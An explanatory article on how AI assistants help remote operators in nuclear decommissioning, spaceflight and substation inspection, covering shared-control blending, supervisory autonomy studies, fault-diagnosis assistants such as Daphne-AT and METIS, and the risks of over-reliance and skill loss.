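# AI assistance for remote operators in hazardous environments: human-centred design and the risk of over-reliance

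## Who are remote operators, and where can an AI assistant help them?

A remote operator is a person who runs equipment in a hazardous place from somewhere else, or who works in an isolated place with expert help far away. Examples include an engineer who uses a robot arm to cut up a contaminated pipe and an astronaut with a failing pump and no pump specialist aboard. Both increasingly work with an assistant, meaning software that helps them perceive, diagnose, decide or act. The software may follow fixed rules, use machine learning or run on a language model. It can make remote work faster and safer. It also changes what operators watch, practise and know, so someone who works well with it on ordinary days may be poorly prepared when it errs or fails. Human-centred design, in this field, means building the software, displays, controls and training so that the operator can still notice trouble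 and act on it.

Some remote operators use robots to inspect converter stations, where high-voltage direct current becomes alternating current for the grid. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, describes one such station owned by the utility National Grid. The conversion equipment fills a five-storey hall the size of a football pitch, and the electrical hazard keeps everyone out while it runs. Staff could look for leaks and other faults only during one scheduled shutdown a year. Looking in from outside helped little because the viewing angles are limited, a National Grid engineer told Boston Dynamics. Once engineers have confirmed that a robot withstands the electrical field, it can walk through the live hall, and its operator can examine equipment that no colleague may approach. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, so it is more reliable about the job than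 about the robot's performance. Robots were already common in ordinary outdoor substations by 2020, when CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, reported that over 1,000 were patrolling them. These robots carry visible-light and infrared cameras, and sensors for partial discharge, the small sparks that point to failing insulation.

### Safe operators and isolated crews

As in the valve hall, operators in most nuclear decommissioning, undersea work, dangerous parts of mines and collapsed buildings stay safe while the machine is exposed to the hazard. In nuclear work, operators may know little about a sealed cell at the start because its design records are often incomplete or out of date. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025), a perspective article from the University of Manchester and the contractor Amentum,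 cites an estimate that uncertainty can reach 300% between the preliminary plan and the work the cell turns out to need. Operators use experience to fill the gap and make sense of poor video, sometimes while running several robot arms at once. Their two rules of thumb are not to make the situation worse and not to get stuck, since a robot that nobody can retrieve adds to the radioactive waste.

Regulators in many countries, including the United Kingdom, often require the operator to have complete control of the remote machine at all times. An assistant that takes over part of the operator's work must therefore be able to hand it back at any moment.

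An isolated crew, by contrast, is in the dangerous place with its equipment, while the experts are elsewhere. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that NASA worked this way for sixty years because a large support team on the ground allowed a smaller crew, a simpler and lighter spacecraft, and a cheaper mission. Flight controllers monitor the spacecraft's systems, plan its activities, make sure the plan is carried out, and diagnose faults. A crew bound for Mars would have to do much of this work itself. Marquez, in *Unique Considerations for Human-Robotic Interaction in Human Spaceflight*, expects about four people on a three-year mission to be responsible for every robot on board, with no way to bring in a robotics specialist. A wintering party at a polar station or the engineers of a ship in mid-ocean are less isolated. They can usually talk to a specialist without much delay,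 but the specialist may not be able to reach them for weeks.

The two situations can also occur together. On 14 January 2015 an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin from the cooling system. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew shut themselves in the Russian segment. Controllers on the ground noticed that the expected signs of a real leak were missing, and traced the alarm to a faulty data unit. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm, and air measurements found no ammonia. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) considers how a crew on the way to Mars could handle such an alarm without those controllers. In the proposed design, a small flying robot measures the air in the closed module, software ranks the possible causes, and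 the crew decides whether to authorise the restart. These astronauts are cut off from the experts on Earth and are also running a machine in a room they are not allowed to enter. The designers have shown that a prototype's parts work together, but have not yet tested whether crews diagnose faults better with it.

### What distance removes

Remote operators lose information they would otherwise get through touch. Nuclear workers handle some dangerous substances in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall, and through the gloves they can feel a stuck lid begin to give. With a robot arm that returns no sense of force, they have to infer this from a picture. Remote operators also lose smell and the other bodily impressions that people collect without trying. In the Mars version of the ammonia alarm, the assistant asks the crew whether anyone noticed irritation, haze or unusual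 noise before leaving the module. The crew can provide this evidence only because they had been inside.

Remote operators can still see the site, but their view is limited. Operators of mobile robots often work from flat video, and *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026) describes how they must mentally reconstruct the scene in three dimensions while scanning the edges of the picture for obstacles. The robot's cameras show only a narrow part of the site. In unfamiliar places, operators discover the layout only as they drive, which leaves gaps in their mental map (*Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation*, 2025). A dropped tool that leaves the frame can take time to find even when it is close to the gripper, a problem that *SPOT* (2026) aims to reduce for operators of humanoid robots. Underwater vehicles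 may also move without a command, and *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026) gives the example of one drifting towards an obstacle that its operator cannot see. Adding more images is an imperfect remedy because operators already rely mostly on sight.

Local context is harder to restore, because nobody knows in advance which part of it will matter. Suppose a vibration sensor on a substation transformer shows a sudden rise. The reading is correct, but the cause is a road crew breaking up tarmac outside the fence. An engineer on the site would hear the roadworks and dismiss the rise. An operator a hundred kilometres away has the reading and several plausible explanations, most of them involving the transformer. An assistant that has only the transformer's data can do no better, however well it analyses vibration. A second vibration sensor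 on the same transformer would only confirm the reading, but a phone call to someone nearby might identify the cause.

Delay also deprives operators of immediate feedback. On a site's own network, distance adds almost no delay, because light covers ten kilometres in about a thirtieth of a millisecond. Nearly all the lag an operator notices comes from cameras, video compression and network equipment. For the Moon, Frank gives 1.2 to 5 seconds as representative. He also calls the delays of past crewed missions practically non-existent, which is fair for talking a crew through a repair, but steering is more sensitive to delay. If the delay is five seconds each way, a vehicle moving at one metre per second travels five metres while the picture of a rock reaches the operator, and another five while the command to stop travels back.

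A message between Earth and Mars can take up to 22 minutes one way, according to Lopez-Francos and colleagues, so a question and its answer can take 44 minutes even if the expert replies at once. Marquez notes that about every two years the Sun comes between the two planets and blocks communication.

### Ways of sharing the work

How far away a machine is and how quickly it responds limit how a person can control it. In *teleoperation*, the operator directly controls each movement of the distant machine, for example by moving a stick that a robotic arm follows. In *shared control*, the operator's and the assistant's commands combine into one movement, as when an operator pushes an arm towards a valve while software bends its path around a pipe. Some engineers apply this term to any system that can switch between manual and assisted modes, but the narrow meaning is more useful for working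 out who caused a movement. In *supervisory control*, the operator sets goals, watches and intervenes while the machine carries out the steps. When the delay is many minutes, only supervisory control works for driving a rover, because the rover has to avoid the next rock before anyone on Earth can know it is there.

All these arrangements depend on the operator's *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) applies this to inspecting a site through a robot, where the operator has to judge whether the robot will fit through a gap, keep track of the route, find the target, and know how each camera view relates to the robot's body. Perception, understanding and foresight can fail separately. An operator may see a dark patch under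 a pipe and take it for a shadow, or recognise a leak without foreseeing that the robot's next turn will take it through the puddle. Operators also need to be aware of what the assistant is doing. Someone who understands the site perfectly but wrongly believes that collision avoidance is on may be surprised by a collision.

### Four stages of help

Saying that an operator has an AI assistant is vague, because the assistant might only point a camera or might run the whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to be more exact. It observes that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and divides the work that automation can take over into four stages.

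The first is gathering information. For example, a substation patrol robot follows a set route and records the temperature of each connector, and a person interprets the readings.

The next step an assistant can help with is analysing the information. NASA's Advanced Caution and Warning software, which Frank describes, checks roughly 2,500 measurements from the Orion spacecraft once a second against about 3,500 possible failures, from a bad sensor to the loss of a major component. It offers a single diagnosis that accounts for the alarms a controller might otherwise see separately.

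At the third stage, the assistant helps to choose an action. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes planned by a generative AI model, a job that human planners typically do by hand. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that engineers used Anthropic's Claude models, which worked from the same imagery and data as the human planners and produced waypoints, the fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. The planning also involved some analysis. ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days* reports that the model first identified sand traps, boulder fields and rocky outcrops, then drew a path around them.

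The last stage is carrying out the action. On the same drives, once the waypoints were set, the rover's own navigation system took over and processed images as the rover moved. This system is separate from the language model and would have done the same work on a route from a human planner. A designer can therefore decide how much to automate at each stage. For example, an operator might accept a fully automatic diagnosis and then choose the response unaided.

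Within each stage, an assistant can give more or less help. At the stage of carrying out an action, a low level of help might be restricting a robot arm to movement along one axis or in one plane. Automatic collision avoidance is a higher level, and a ready-made sequence that opens a hatch or picks up a tool is higher still. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* sets out a similar scale. The *degree of automation* is higher when the assistant does more within a stage and when its help extends to later stages.

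The result is a ranking without a unit of measurement, and some pairs of systems cannot be ranked against each other. For example, one assistant might diagnose every fault by itself and then give no further help, while another leaves the diagnosis to the operator but offers a short list of possible repairs. There is no common scale for weighing the first assistant's greater help at an earlier stage against the second's smaller help at a later one, so we cannot say which is more automated.

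### Reliance, over-reliance and dependence

Operators have to rely on an assistant at least sometimes to benefit from it, so reliance is not in itself a fault. It is justified when the available evidence supports it, even if the assistant turns out to be wrong. The station crew of 2015 were right to isolate themselves, even though a data unit was later found to be faulty, because they had an alarm for a gas that could kill them and no measurement that contradicted it.

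*Over-reliance* is following or trusting an assistant when the available evidence should have led the operator to doubt it. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call this misuse of automation and connect it with monitoring failures and biased decisions. For example, an operator might keep driving because the display shows a clear path, even though the camera view beside it shows a cable across the floor. Real cases are seldom this clear. The Mars rover Opportunity got stuck in a sand dune on its 446th Martian day, and engineers needed a month to free it. Marquez suggests that operators may have relied too much on the rover's abilities, or may simply have misunderstood them. We can't tell from the outcome alone whether this was over-reliance, because that depends on what the team could have known before the drive.

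*Dependence* means that an operator performs worse without the assistant than before having it, or can no longer do the task alone. For example, someone who could once guide a robot arm through a narrow hatch by hand might, after two years with automatic collision avoidance, scrape the frame whenever it is off. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that people who are less actively involved may lose relevant knowledge or skills in the long term.

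Either condition can occur without the other. A skilled newcomer can follow a bad recommendation on the first day, before losing any manual skill. An operator who has used an excellent assistant for years, and trusted it only as much as the evidence warranted, may still be unable to finish the job when the assistant stops working.

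## How does an assistant help to steer a distant machine?

An assistant can make steering easier without making any of the movements itself. A predictive display, for example, draws an outline over the delayed video to show where the machine should be by now. Software at the operator's end applies each stick movement at once to a model of the machine's shape and speed, and moves the outline while the command is still travelling to the real machine. If an arm moves at 5 cm/s and the operator sees the result of each command 0.6 seconds after giving it, the video shows the arm 3 cm short of where the commands already given will take it. A careful operator who has only the video makes a small movement, then waits for the picture to catch up before making another. The outline lets the operator keep moving and use the video as a check.

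The outline is only as accurate as the model. It is usually accurate for an arm in free air, because engineers know the arm's dimensions and motors well. It is much less accurate for a wheel that slips on wet concrete or a pipe that gives when the gripper touches it, and it can pass through a bracket that is missing from the model. Operators therefore still have good reason to move and wait when the machine is near contact.

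The effect of delay depends on the task and on video quality. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, measured the effects of both delay and video quality on 25 people who drove a simulated car remotely. Their equipment already had a lag of about 413 milliseconds, and the delay they added brought the total to roughly 500 to 700. With 300 milliseconds added and fairly good video, people drove within 2 km/h of their speed in the best condition, but this no longer held with the same delay and heavily compressed video. Delay and poor video each raised the drivers' workload, so an unchanged speed can hide extra effort. Nobody in the study had a predictive display, but the results suggest a limit to what one could achieve, since it can compensate for delay but not for blurred video.

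### Force feedback and virtual barriers

With force feedback, a motor in the control stick pushes back on the operator's hand when the distant arm presses against something. This restores some of the sense of touch that remote operators lose. Delay is a problem here too, because a late push opposes a movement the operator has already changed. The operator then corrects for the push, and the hand and the arm can start to swing back and forth.

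One remedy is to compute the force from a model at the operator's end instead of waiting for the real force signal. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* proposes something similar, a "haptic digital twin". This simulated copy of the nuclear cell would be updated with live data from 3D cameras and radiation sensors, and would let the operator feel the robot's motion and collisions.

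Software can also create a virtual barrier, a surface that exists only in the control system, such as a plane 10 cm in front of a fragile pipe. If the operator pushes the arm past the plane, the stick pushes back with a force F = kx, where x is the depth past the plane and k is the barrier's stiffness. If k is 1,000 newtons per metre, going 1 cm past it produces 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. An operator who is sure the barrier is in the wrong place can push through it.

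A stricter design puts a virtual barrier, such as a plane in front of a pipe, in the robot's controller. The controller removes the part of a command that would move the arm across the plane and carries out the rest, so the arm slides along the surface. This protects the pipe even when the operator is not paying attention. But the records of old nuclear cells are often wrong, and a barrier based on them may leave the pipe unprotected and keep the arm away from a valve the operator needs to reach.

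### Shared control and the wrong goal

In shared control, the assistant contributes to the movement itself, usually based on a guess about where the operator is going, whereas a barrier affects only movements that would cross it. Many times a second, the software reads the operator's input, estimates the goal, computes a command that would help reach it, and blends this command with the operator's own.

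The input may be a stick movement, a glance or the electrical activity of a muscle. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to infer a user's goal from such signals, mostly for medical devices. Some systems use networks trained on past behaviour, and others use explicit models of how people move. The easiest method to work through by hand keeps a running probability for each possible goal.

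Suppose a robotic arm faces two valves, left and right, which are equally likely to be the target. The operator moves the stick slightly to the right, which is twice as likely if the target is the right valve as if it is the left. The odds in favour of the right valve go from 1:1 to 2:1. After three such readings they are 8:1, a probability of 89%. But the operator wants the left valve and has moved right only to get round a pipe. The software has counted one detour as three independent pieces of evidence, and so assigns a high probability to the wrong valve.

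Next the assistant computes the command it would give if the estimate were correct, and combines the two commands:

u = (1 − a)h + a·r

Here h is the operator's command, r is the assistant's, u is the command the arm carries out, and a is the assistant's weight, between 0 and 1. The operator has pure teleoperation when a = 0, and the stick has no effect when a = 1. Designers often let a rise with the software's confidence in the goal, as Farhadi and colleagues describe.

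Now the operator has cleared the pipe and pushes left, towards the intended valve. Count movement to the left as positive. The operator's command is h = +5 cm/s, the assistant's is r = −5 cm/s, and the weight is a = 0.6:

u = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = 2 − 3 = −1 cm/s

The arm moves away from the operator's target at 1 cm/s while the operator pushes towards it. Just to hold the arm still, the operator would have to command 7.5 cm/s, which is impossible if the stick's limit is 5 cm/s. The error may also reinforce itself, because if the goal estimate uses the arm's position, the drift to the right counts as further evidence for the right-hand valve. An operator with delayed video might well mistake the wrong movement for lag at first and push harder.

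When the two commands are equal and opposite, the arm stands still at a = 0.5 and reverses at any higher weight, so a lot depends on how the designer sets a. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) calls choosing this weight the hard part of an otherwise simple formula, because the right value varies with the task, the operator's skill, intention and preferences, and the uncertainty of the robot's plan.

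Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended people's commands with those of a pretrained robot model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They compared three rules for setting a, the robot model's share of control. When the person gave any input, the takeover rule set a to 0, the fixed blend set it to 0.5, and the third rule set it to 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. Under all three rules, the robot model had full control whenever the person gave no input, so letting go of the stick did not stop the arm.

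Fourteen people tried the rules in simulation. They succeeded in 44.0% of attempts both by teleoperation alone and with the fixed blend, in 65.5% with takeover and in 75.0% with the angle rule. Takeover's gain over teleoperation was not statistically significant. The robot model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts. The fixed blend improved neither success nor workload, which Zhou and colleagues think was probably because one task needed sustained movement opposite to the model's, as in the valve example with the weight at 0.5. On a real arm, with different tasks and 13 people, the fixed blend did raise success, from 34.5% to 64.3%, although takeover did best at 77.4%.

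The angle rule would have let the operator at the valves keep control. For opposite commands it gives the assistant a weight of about 0.002, so the arm moves at +4.98 cm/s, almost exactly as commanded. But it favours the operator in every direct conflict, even when the operator is about to hit a cable outside the picture. Obstacle avoidance needs a weight that doesn't drop when the commands conflict. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes such a controller, which blends avoidance commands with the operator's joypad commands at a constant ratio. (Its weight applies to the human's command, while the weight in the formula above applies to the assistant's, so 0.6 in one paper can mean 0.4 in another.) A designer who wants both kinds of help probably has to treat them separately, so that the operator can override the goal estimate but not the collision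 check.

*BlenDAgger* (2026) uses the same formula without a list of goals. It blends a person's corrections with a robot's learned behaviour, then trains the robot further on the result. With no list, it cannot misidentify a goal, but the learned behaviour can still take the arm to the wrong object.

Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred to keep control even when more assistance would have given better results.

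### Letting the machine carry out the movement

In supervised autonomy, the operator chooses a goal, for example by selecting a valve on the screen, and the machine plans and carries out the whole movement. The software no longer has to infer the goal from the operator's stick movements, and the operator mainly watches and corrects the machine.

In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023) compared three levels of automation in two studies with the same 13 participants. Watching through cameras, each participant used a robot arm to put three coloured objects into matching boxes in a set order. In manual control, the arm followed a hand-held controller. In what the paper calls shared control, the participant and the robot took turns moving the arm. The participant brought it close to an object or box and pressed a button, and the robot then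 did the precise grasp or placement. The software identified the target as a spot the participant had looked at for more than a tenth of a second, with the gripper within 50 mm of it. In supervisory control, the robot did the whole sequence while the participant confirmed its actions and corrected any errors.

In the first study the robot made no errors, and these were the averages:

| Measure | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
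|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 116 | 83 | 44 |
| Distance the gripper travelled (metres) | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 57 | 77 | 93 |
| Time looking at the targets and camera views | 71% | 63% | 48% |
| Engagement in arm movement | 76% | 82% | 19% |

Supervisory control was much faster and took much less effort, and 12 of the 13 participants preferred it. While using it, participants looked at the task for less than half the time and kept their arms relaxed, which left them less ready to take over. This had no ill effect because the robot never failed.

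The second study left out manual control and added errors to shared and supervisory control. In a sequence error, the robot picked the wrong object or chose the wrong box. In a grasp or placement error, it missed the object or put it down off target. Between one and three of the six actions in each trial went wrong, and participants could correct an error only before the grasp or placement was complete. Three sequence errors made the task significantly longer under both types of control, while three grasp or placement errors did so only under supervisory control. Sequence errors also took more physical effort to correct. Five of 78 trials failed under shared control and 7 of 78 under supervisory control, too small a difference to show that either was safer.

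Lin and colleagues found that as errors increased, many participants still let the robot do five or all six of the actions and stepped in only for corrections, although a few gave up on it and did most of the task by hand. When asked about frequent errors, five participants preferred manual control and five still preferred supervisory control. Twelve of the 13 were more willing to use the automation when it made grasp or placement errors, which are easier to fix. Some rated the two arrangements about equally because they felt more engaged and better able to catch errors under shared control.

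This is useful evidence about how people correct errors they expect. Every trial in the second study contained at least one error, so participants had good reason to keep watching. We cannot tell from the results how well they would notice a single bad grasp after hundreds of good ones. An experiment with a simulated space arm, covered later, examines failure more directly.

Most of Lin and colleagues' participants were experienced video-game players who had at most ten minutes' practice on each interface. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) reports a study of 12 people with experience of remote robots. Six had expertise in bomb disposal, including three professional technicians. The other six had operated MIT's robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US contest for disaster-response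 robots.

Operators controlled a robot with two arms and 14 joints. The tasks were to drop a cylinder into a container, to steady a box with one hand while pulling a cylinder out of it with the other, and to open a cabinet and press a button inside. In two of the four interfaces, the robot copied the movements of a small replica of its arms. One of these gave the operator only camera views, and the other added a 3D view. In the third, the operator dragged virtual hands to a target position on the screen and software worked out the motion. The fourth added assisted planning, in which the software proposed each step and played it as an animation, and the operator could approve the step or set the virtual hands instead.

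Over 288 runs, assisted planning took about as long as direct control with the replica. It led to fewer unintended collisions with the target object than any other interface, and to lower overall workload. Earlier studies had tended to find that such help improved accuracy but took more time. Dragging the virtual hands without suggestions was slowest, particularly for the bomb-disposal group. The former contest operators had an advantage with that method because their team had built the software for the contest. Once the system supplied suggestions, the two groups' times no longer differed significantly. Although the 3D view gave operators more information, it made control with the replica slower, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

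A preview lets the operator stop a bad movement before the robot makes it, which blending cannot do because it has already combined the operator's command with the assistant's. It is unclear whether experts would use a preview this way. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues kept the objects in the same positions for every trial of a task and included no wrong suggestions, so their study does not measure how carefully people check an animation that is nearly always right.

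### What an operator added in the field

Robots can take still more initiative and choose where to go. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied 16 search missions with robots from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They modelled the missions on another DARPA contest, in which robots search underground spaces for objects such as ropes, drills and dummies that stand in for survivors. Reporting an object scored a point if the report identified it correctly and gave its location to within 5 metres.

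The researchers analysed four of the missions, all hour-long runs in natural caves. Operators steered robots directly for only 8.65 minutes in total, 3.6% of the time, mostly to send them to new areas. The teams found 16 of 44 objects, including two that the operator spotted by inspecting the map.

The other 12 were half-hour runs at a test site in Brisbane, with three or four robots and two operators who each had about 100 runs behind them. An operator first directed the robots on a course and then watched them search it without direction. For 70% of the time in the directed runs, the robots worked autonomously within tasks or priority areas that the operator had set. Direct steering averaged about two minutes per run. (The paper gives its share of mission time as 7.6% in one place and 1.25% in another, but it was small either way.)

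The robots' finds scored 90 of a possible 96 points with direction and 81 without it. The directed robots covered about 17,700 square metres, compared with 15,900 for the others, and made their first find 38 seconds sooner on average. Safety observers handled two incidents in the directed runs and three in the others, too few to compare.

The operators helped largely by knowing what the robots had missed. One operator realised that nobody had searched a third branch of the course and tried to get a robot there before time ran out. Operators also moved robots through narrow gaps where they had stalled, used the map to work out an object's position when the robot's own report was slightly off, and kept robots out of rough ground that another robot had already searched. This added little on easier terrain. In the last pair of missions, the undirected robots found all 16 objects four minutes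 sooner than the directed team. Intervening could also do harm. One operator recalled that taking manual control during an earlier cave run had caused robots to roll over and damage their hardware.

The comparison slightly overstates how well the undirected robots did on their own. Their detectors raised many false alarms, and in both conditions an operator reviewed the detections before submitting any. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to get to a new detection in the directed runs, against 1 minute 8 seconds in the undirected runs. Directing the robots probably slowed them down, but the undirected run always came second on the same course, so they had already seen the objects and may have worked through the list faster for that reason too. After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they would rely on them more, though they could not always tell why a robot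 was doing something. Displays of robot intent should address that problem.

### What nuclear and space teams use now

Nuclear sites have used remotely controlled manipulators since the 1940s, and operators still normally steer them directly. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* describes current good practice as mostly careful preparation, in which teams survey the cell, analyse what could go wrong, and train on a physical mock-up with the same or similar equipment. Training time is scarce because there are usually only one or two robot systems. A haptic digital twin could let more people practise, but in 2025 it was still a proposal.

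The same article describes combining collision avoidance, ready-made actions and manual control in one system as a research problem. The main difficulty is computing safe movements for grasping and tool use while a person is also controlling or supervising the arm. Rules that require the operator to have complete control mean the system must also return smoothly to manual operation, which raises the question of how to hand over control. Each added function also makes the system harder to validate. According to the article, which cites early prototypes, the benefits should arrive over the coming decade.

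The 2026 blending results are also demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues' arm responded to the controller in about 15 milliseconds, so its success is weak evidence that the method would work over a link with half a second of lag. Neither that study nor *BlenDAgger* tested its method in a radioactive cell or in space.

A language model chose waypoints for the Perseverance rover's drives on Mars in December 2025 as a demonstration, while the rover's own navigation was already part of mission operations.

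## How does an assistant help to diagnose faults and choose what to do?

When a machine breaks down, its operator has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it, often with specialists minutes or days away. An assistant can do some of this work, from noticing the first abnormal reading to checking that a repair has succeeded.

Suppose carbon dioxide seems to be building up in a spacecraft cabin on the way to Mars. The assistant first has to detect the problem. The simplest method is to compare each sensor reading with a normal range and raise an alarm when a reading falls outside it. If the reading starts at 2.5 millimetres of mercury and rises by 0.1 an hour, an alarm set at 4 would not sound for 15 hours. Setting it at 3 would cut the wait to five hours, but the alarm might then go off whenever several people exercise at once.

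Next the assistant ranks the possible causes. A clogged filter would let the gas accumulate, whereas a faulty sensor would only make it appear to accumulate. Both can produce the same rising line in the *telemetry*, the stream of measurements from the spacecraft's sensors, so further analysis of the telemetry may not distinguish the two causes, but a crew member who looks at the filter might. Suppose the assistant starts by treating the two causes as equally likely, and a filter looks clean one time in ten when it is clogged and nine times in ten when it is not. If the crew member reports a clean filter, the probability of a faulty sensor rises from 50% to 90%.

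What to do also depends on what would happen if the most likely diagnosis were wrong. There is a 10% chance that the air is bad, and if the crew dismissed the alarm they would keep breathing it. A hand-held meter reading takes a few minutes and would protect them, so a good assistant would recommend it first. If the meter shows normal air, the assistant retrieves the procedure for replacing the sensor and the crew carry it out. They can be fairly sure the repair worked once the new sensor agrees with the meter. The alarm staying silent is weaker evidence, because a faulty replacement could read too low to trigger it.

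### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

Researchers at Texas A&M University built an assistant called Daphne-AT to help astronauts detect, diagnose and resolve faults in life-support equipment. Selva, Josan and colleagues describe the first version in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*. It receives live telemetry and looks up information in a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link records how two things are related. The graph's several hundred nodes and links connect parts of the life-support system to the faults that can affect them, and those faults to the procedures that resolve them. The researchers took most of this information from procedures that crews already used in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat at Johnson Space Center where people live in isolation to simulate a space mission.

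*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which 12 people with a background in science or engineering worked in a virtual 3D model of the habitat. Each person had one session with the assistant and one without, and faced five time-sensitive faults in each. On average, they correctly identified, diagnosed and resolved 4.1 of the five faults with Daphne-AT and 2.7 without it. Their score on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 65.97 to 45.53 with the assistant. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.002). Participants also took less time with the assistant, according to Texas A&M University's engineering news service.

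Total situation awareness did not change significantly. The average was 5.19 with the assistant and 4.41 without it, which just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052). These scores came from a questionnaire in which people rate how much attention a situation demanded, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood what was going on. The usual total is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

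An assistant can therefore raise the total score just by making the task less demanding, even if the participant knows no more about the spacecraft. On the separate parts of the questionnaire, participants did report better understanding as well as lower demand. But these are self-ratings, and someone who has accepted a wrong diagnosis may also feel that they understand the situation.

More than 70% of the participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy. That is encouraging for an assistant that gives correct advice, but we can't tell from any of these measures whether the participants would have noticed an incorrect diagnosis.

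### What changed in the habitat

Daphne-AT originally let people ask questions in ordinary language, including by voice. In early tests at HERA, crew members needed to talk to it while their hands were busy with hardware, and needed a wake word to start the exchange. The speech recognition was also much less accurate than it had been in the laboratory. Dutta, Josan and colleagues, in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, think echo inside the habitat was the likely cause. They had to add a dictionary for words that sound alike, such as "two", "to" and "too". Such errors are more serious here than in an ordinary voice assistant, because a misheard word could turn a request about unit two into a request about something else. The researchers eventually dropped the natural-language interface for that series of missions.

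The first version also could not accept observations from the crew. If the telemetry fitted both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor, a crew member who had just looked at the filter could not add what they had seen to the diagnosis. Dutta and colleagues planned a version that would prompt the crew member to inspect the filter, combine the answer with the telemetry and update the diagnosis.

In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) also studied whether the assistant should give reasons. They compared sessions in which participants received only a diagnosis and recommendation with sessions that added an explanation, partly because explanations might build trust and make crews more likely to follow the advice. That helps when the advice is right, but a convincing explanation could also make a mistake harder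 to catch.

In the first HERA mission, from October to December 2021, each of the four crew members worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, again with the assistant for half of them. While the project was still running, Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness.

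The later results were weaker. In HERA, using Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long crews took to resolve faults, Texas A&M Engineering reports. The participants included NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals, whereas those in the laboratory had been graduate students. Daniel Selva, who led the project, thinks training and experience partly explain the difference. The researchers had a limited number of faults to present, and the professionals had more time with the assistant and more chances to practise resolving those faults.

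His explanation is plausible, because a crew that already knows what to do has less to gain from being told. It also limits what the result can tell us about Mars. A crew on a three-year mission may most need help with a fault that nobody has practised, and a comparison on familiar faults would understate that help. On the other hand, we can't assume that the large gain among students would return whenever professionals meet something new. The sample was also small. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, gives it as 16 people on four 45-day missions. (Texas A&M Engineering says eight crews of four.)

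Trust was no higher in the habitat than in the laboratory. On the same questionnaire, the average trust score was 30.67 in the laboratory, 25.95 when HERA crew members worked alone and 30.60 when they worked as a group. The standard error of each figure is about 3, so the gap between the laboratory and the crew members working alone could easily be due to chance.

Daphne-AT is still one of the better-tested assistants of this kind. Researchers have compared the same people's work with and without it in two settings, while most of the newer systems described below have had less testing.

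### METIS and the move to language models

METIS, the Mars Exploration Telemetry-Driven Information System, is an assistant under development for crewed missions. Its designers want it eventually to carry out on board all the activities that ground teams now perform. *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) describes four software agents that divide up the work. A monitoring agent watches the telemetry and passes anything abnormal to a reasoning agent, which looks for similar past cases and derives a response from them. A planning agent then fits the response into the mission timeline, and a commanding agent carries out the revised plan.

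If the reasoning agent finds no suitable past case, it refers the problem to operators on the ground. This is sensible near Earth, but on the way to Mars, a crew facing a new kind of fault would again have to wait for an answer. It would be more worrying if a new fault resembled an old one so closely that the software applied the old remedy. By 2024 the developers of METIS had tested some components on real data from Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station, but had not yet tested the whole system.

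Bensch and colleagues propose extending METIS with a language model, so that astronauts could ask about manuals, procedures and live data in their own words. Daphne-AT's knowledge graph can offer only the facts that people have put into it, while a language model composes its answer word by word, using patterns from its training and whatever text it has been given. It can combine several documents in a clear reply to an oddly worded question, but it can also produce a clear reply when it has no relevant information.

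Bensch and colleagues give the example of an astronaut on a spacewalk who asks how to fix a component. If the model was never given the manual, it may invent plausible steps and recommend an unsuitable tool. The wrong answer is worded as confidently as a right one, so the astronaut cannot easily tell them apart.

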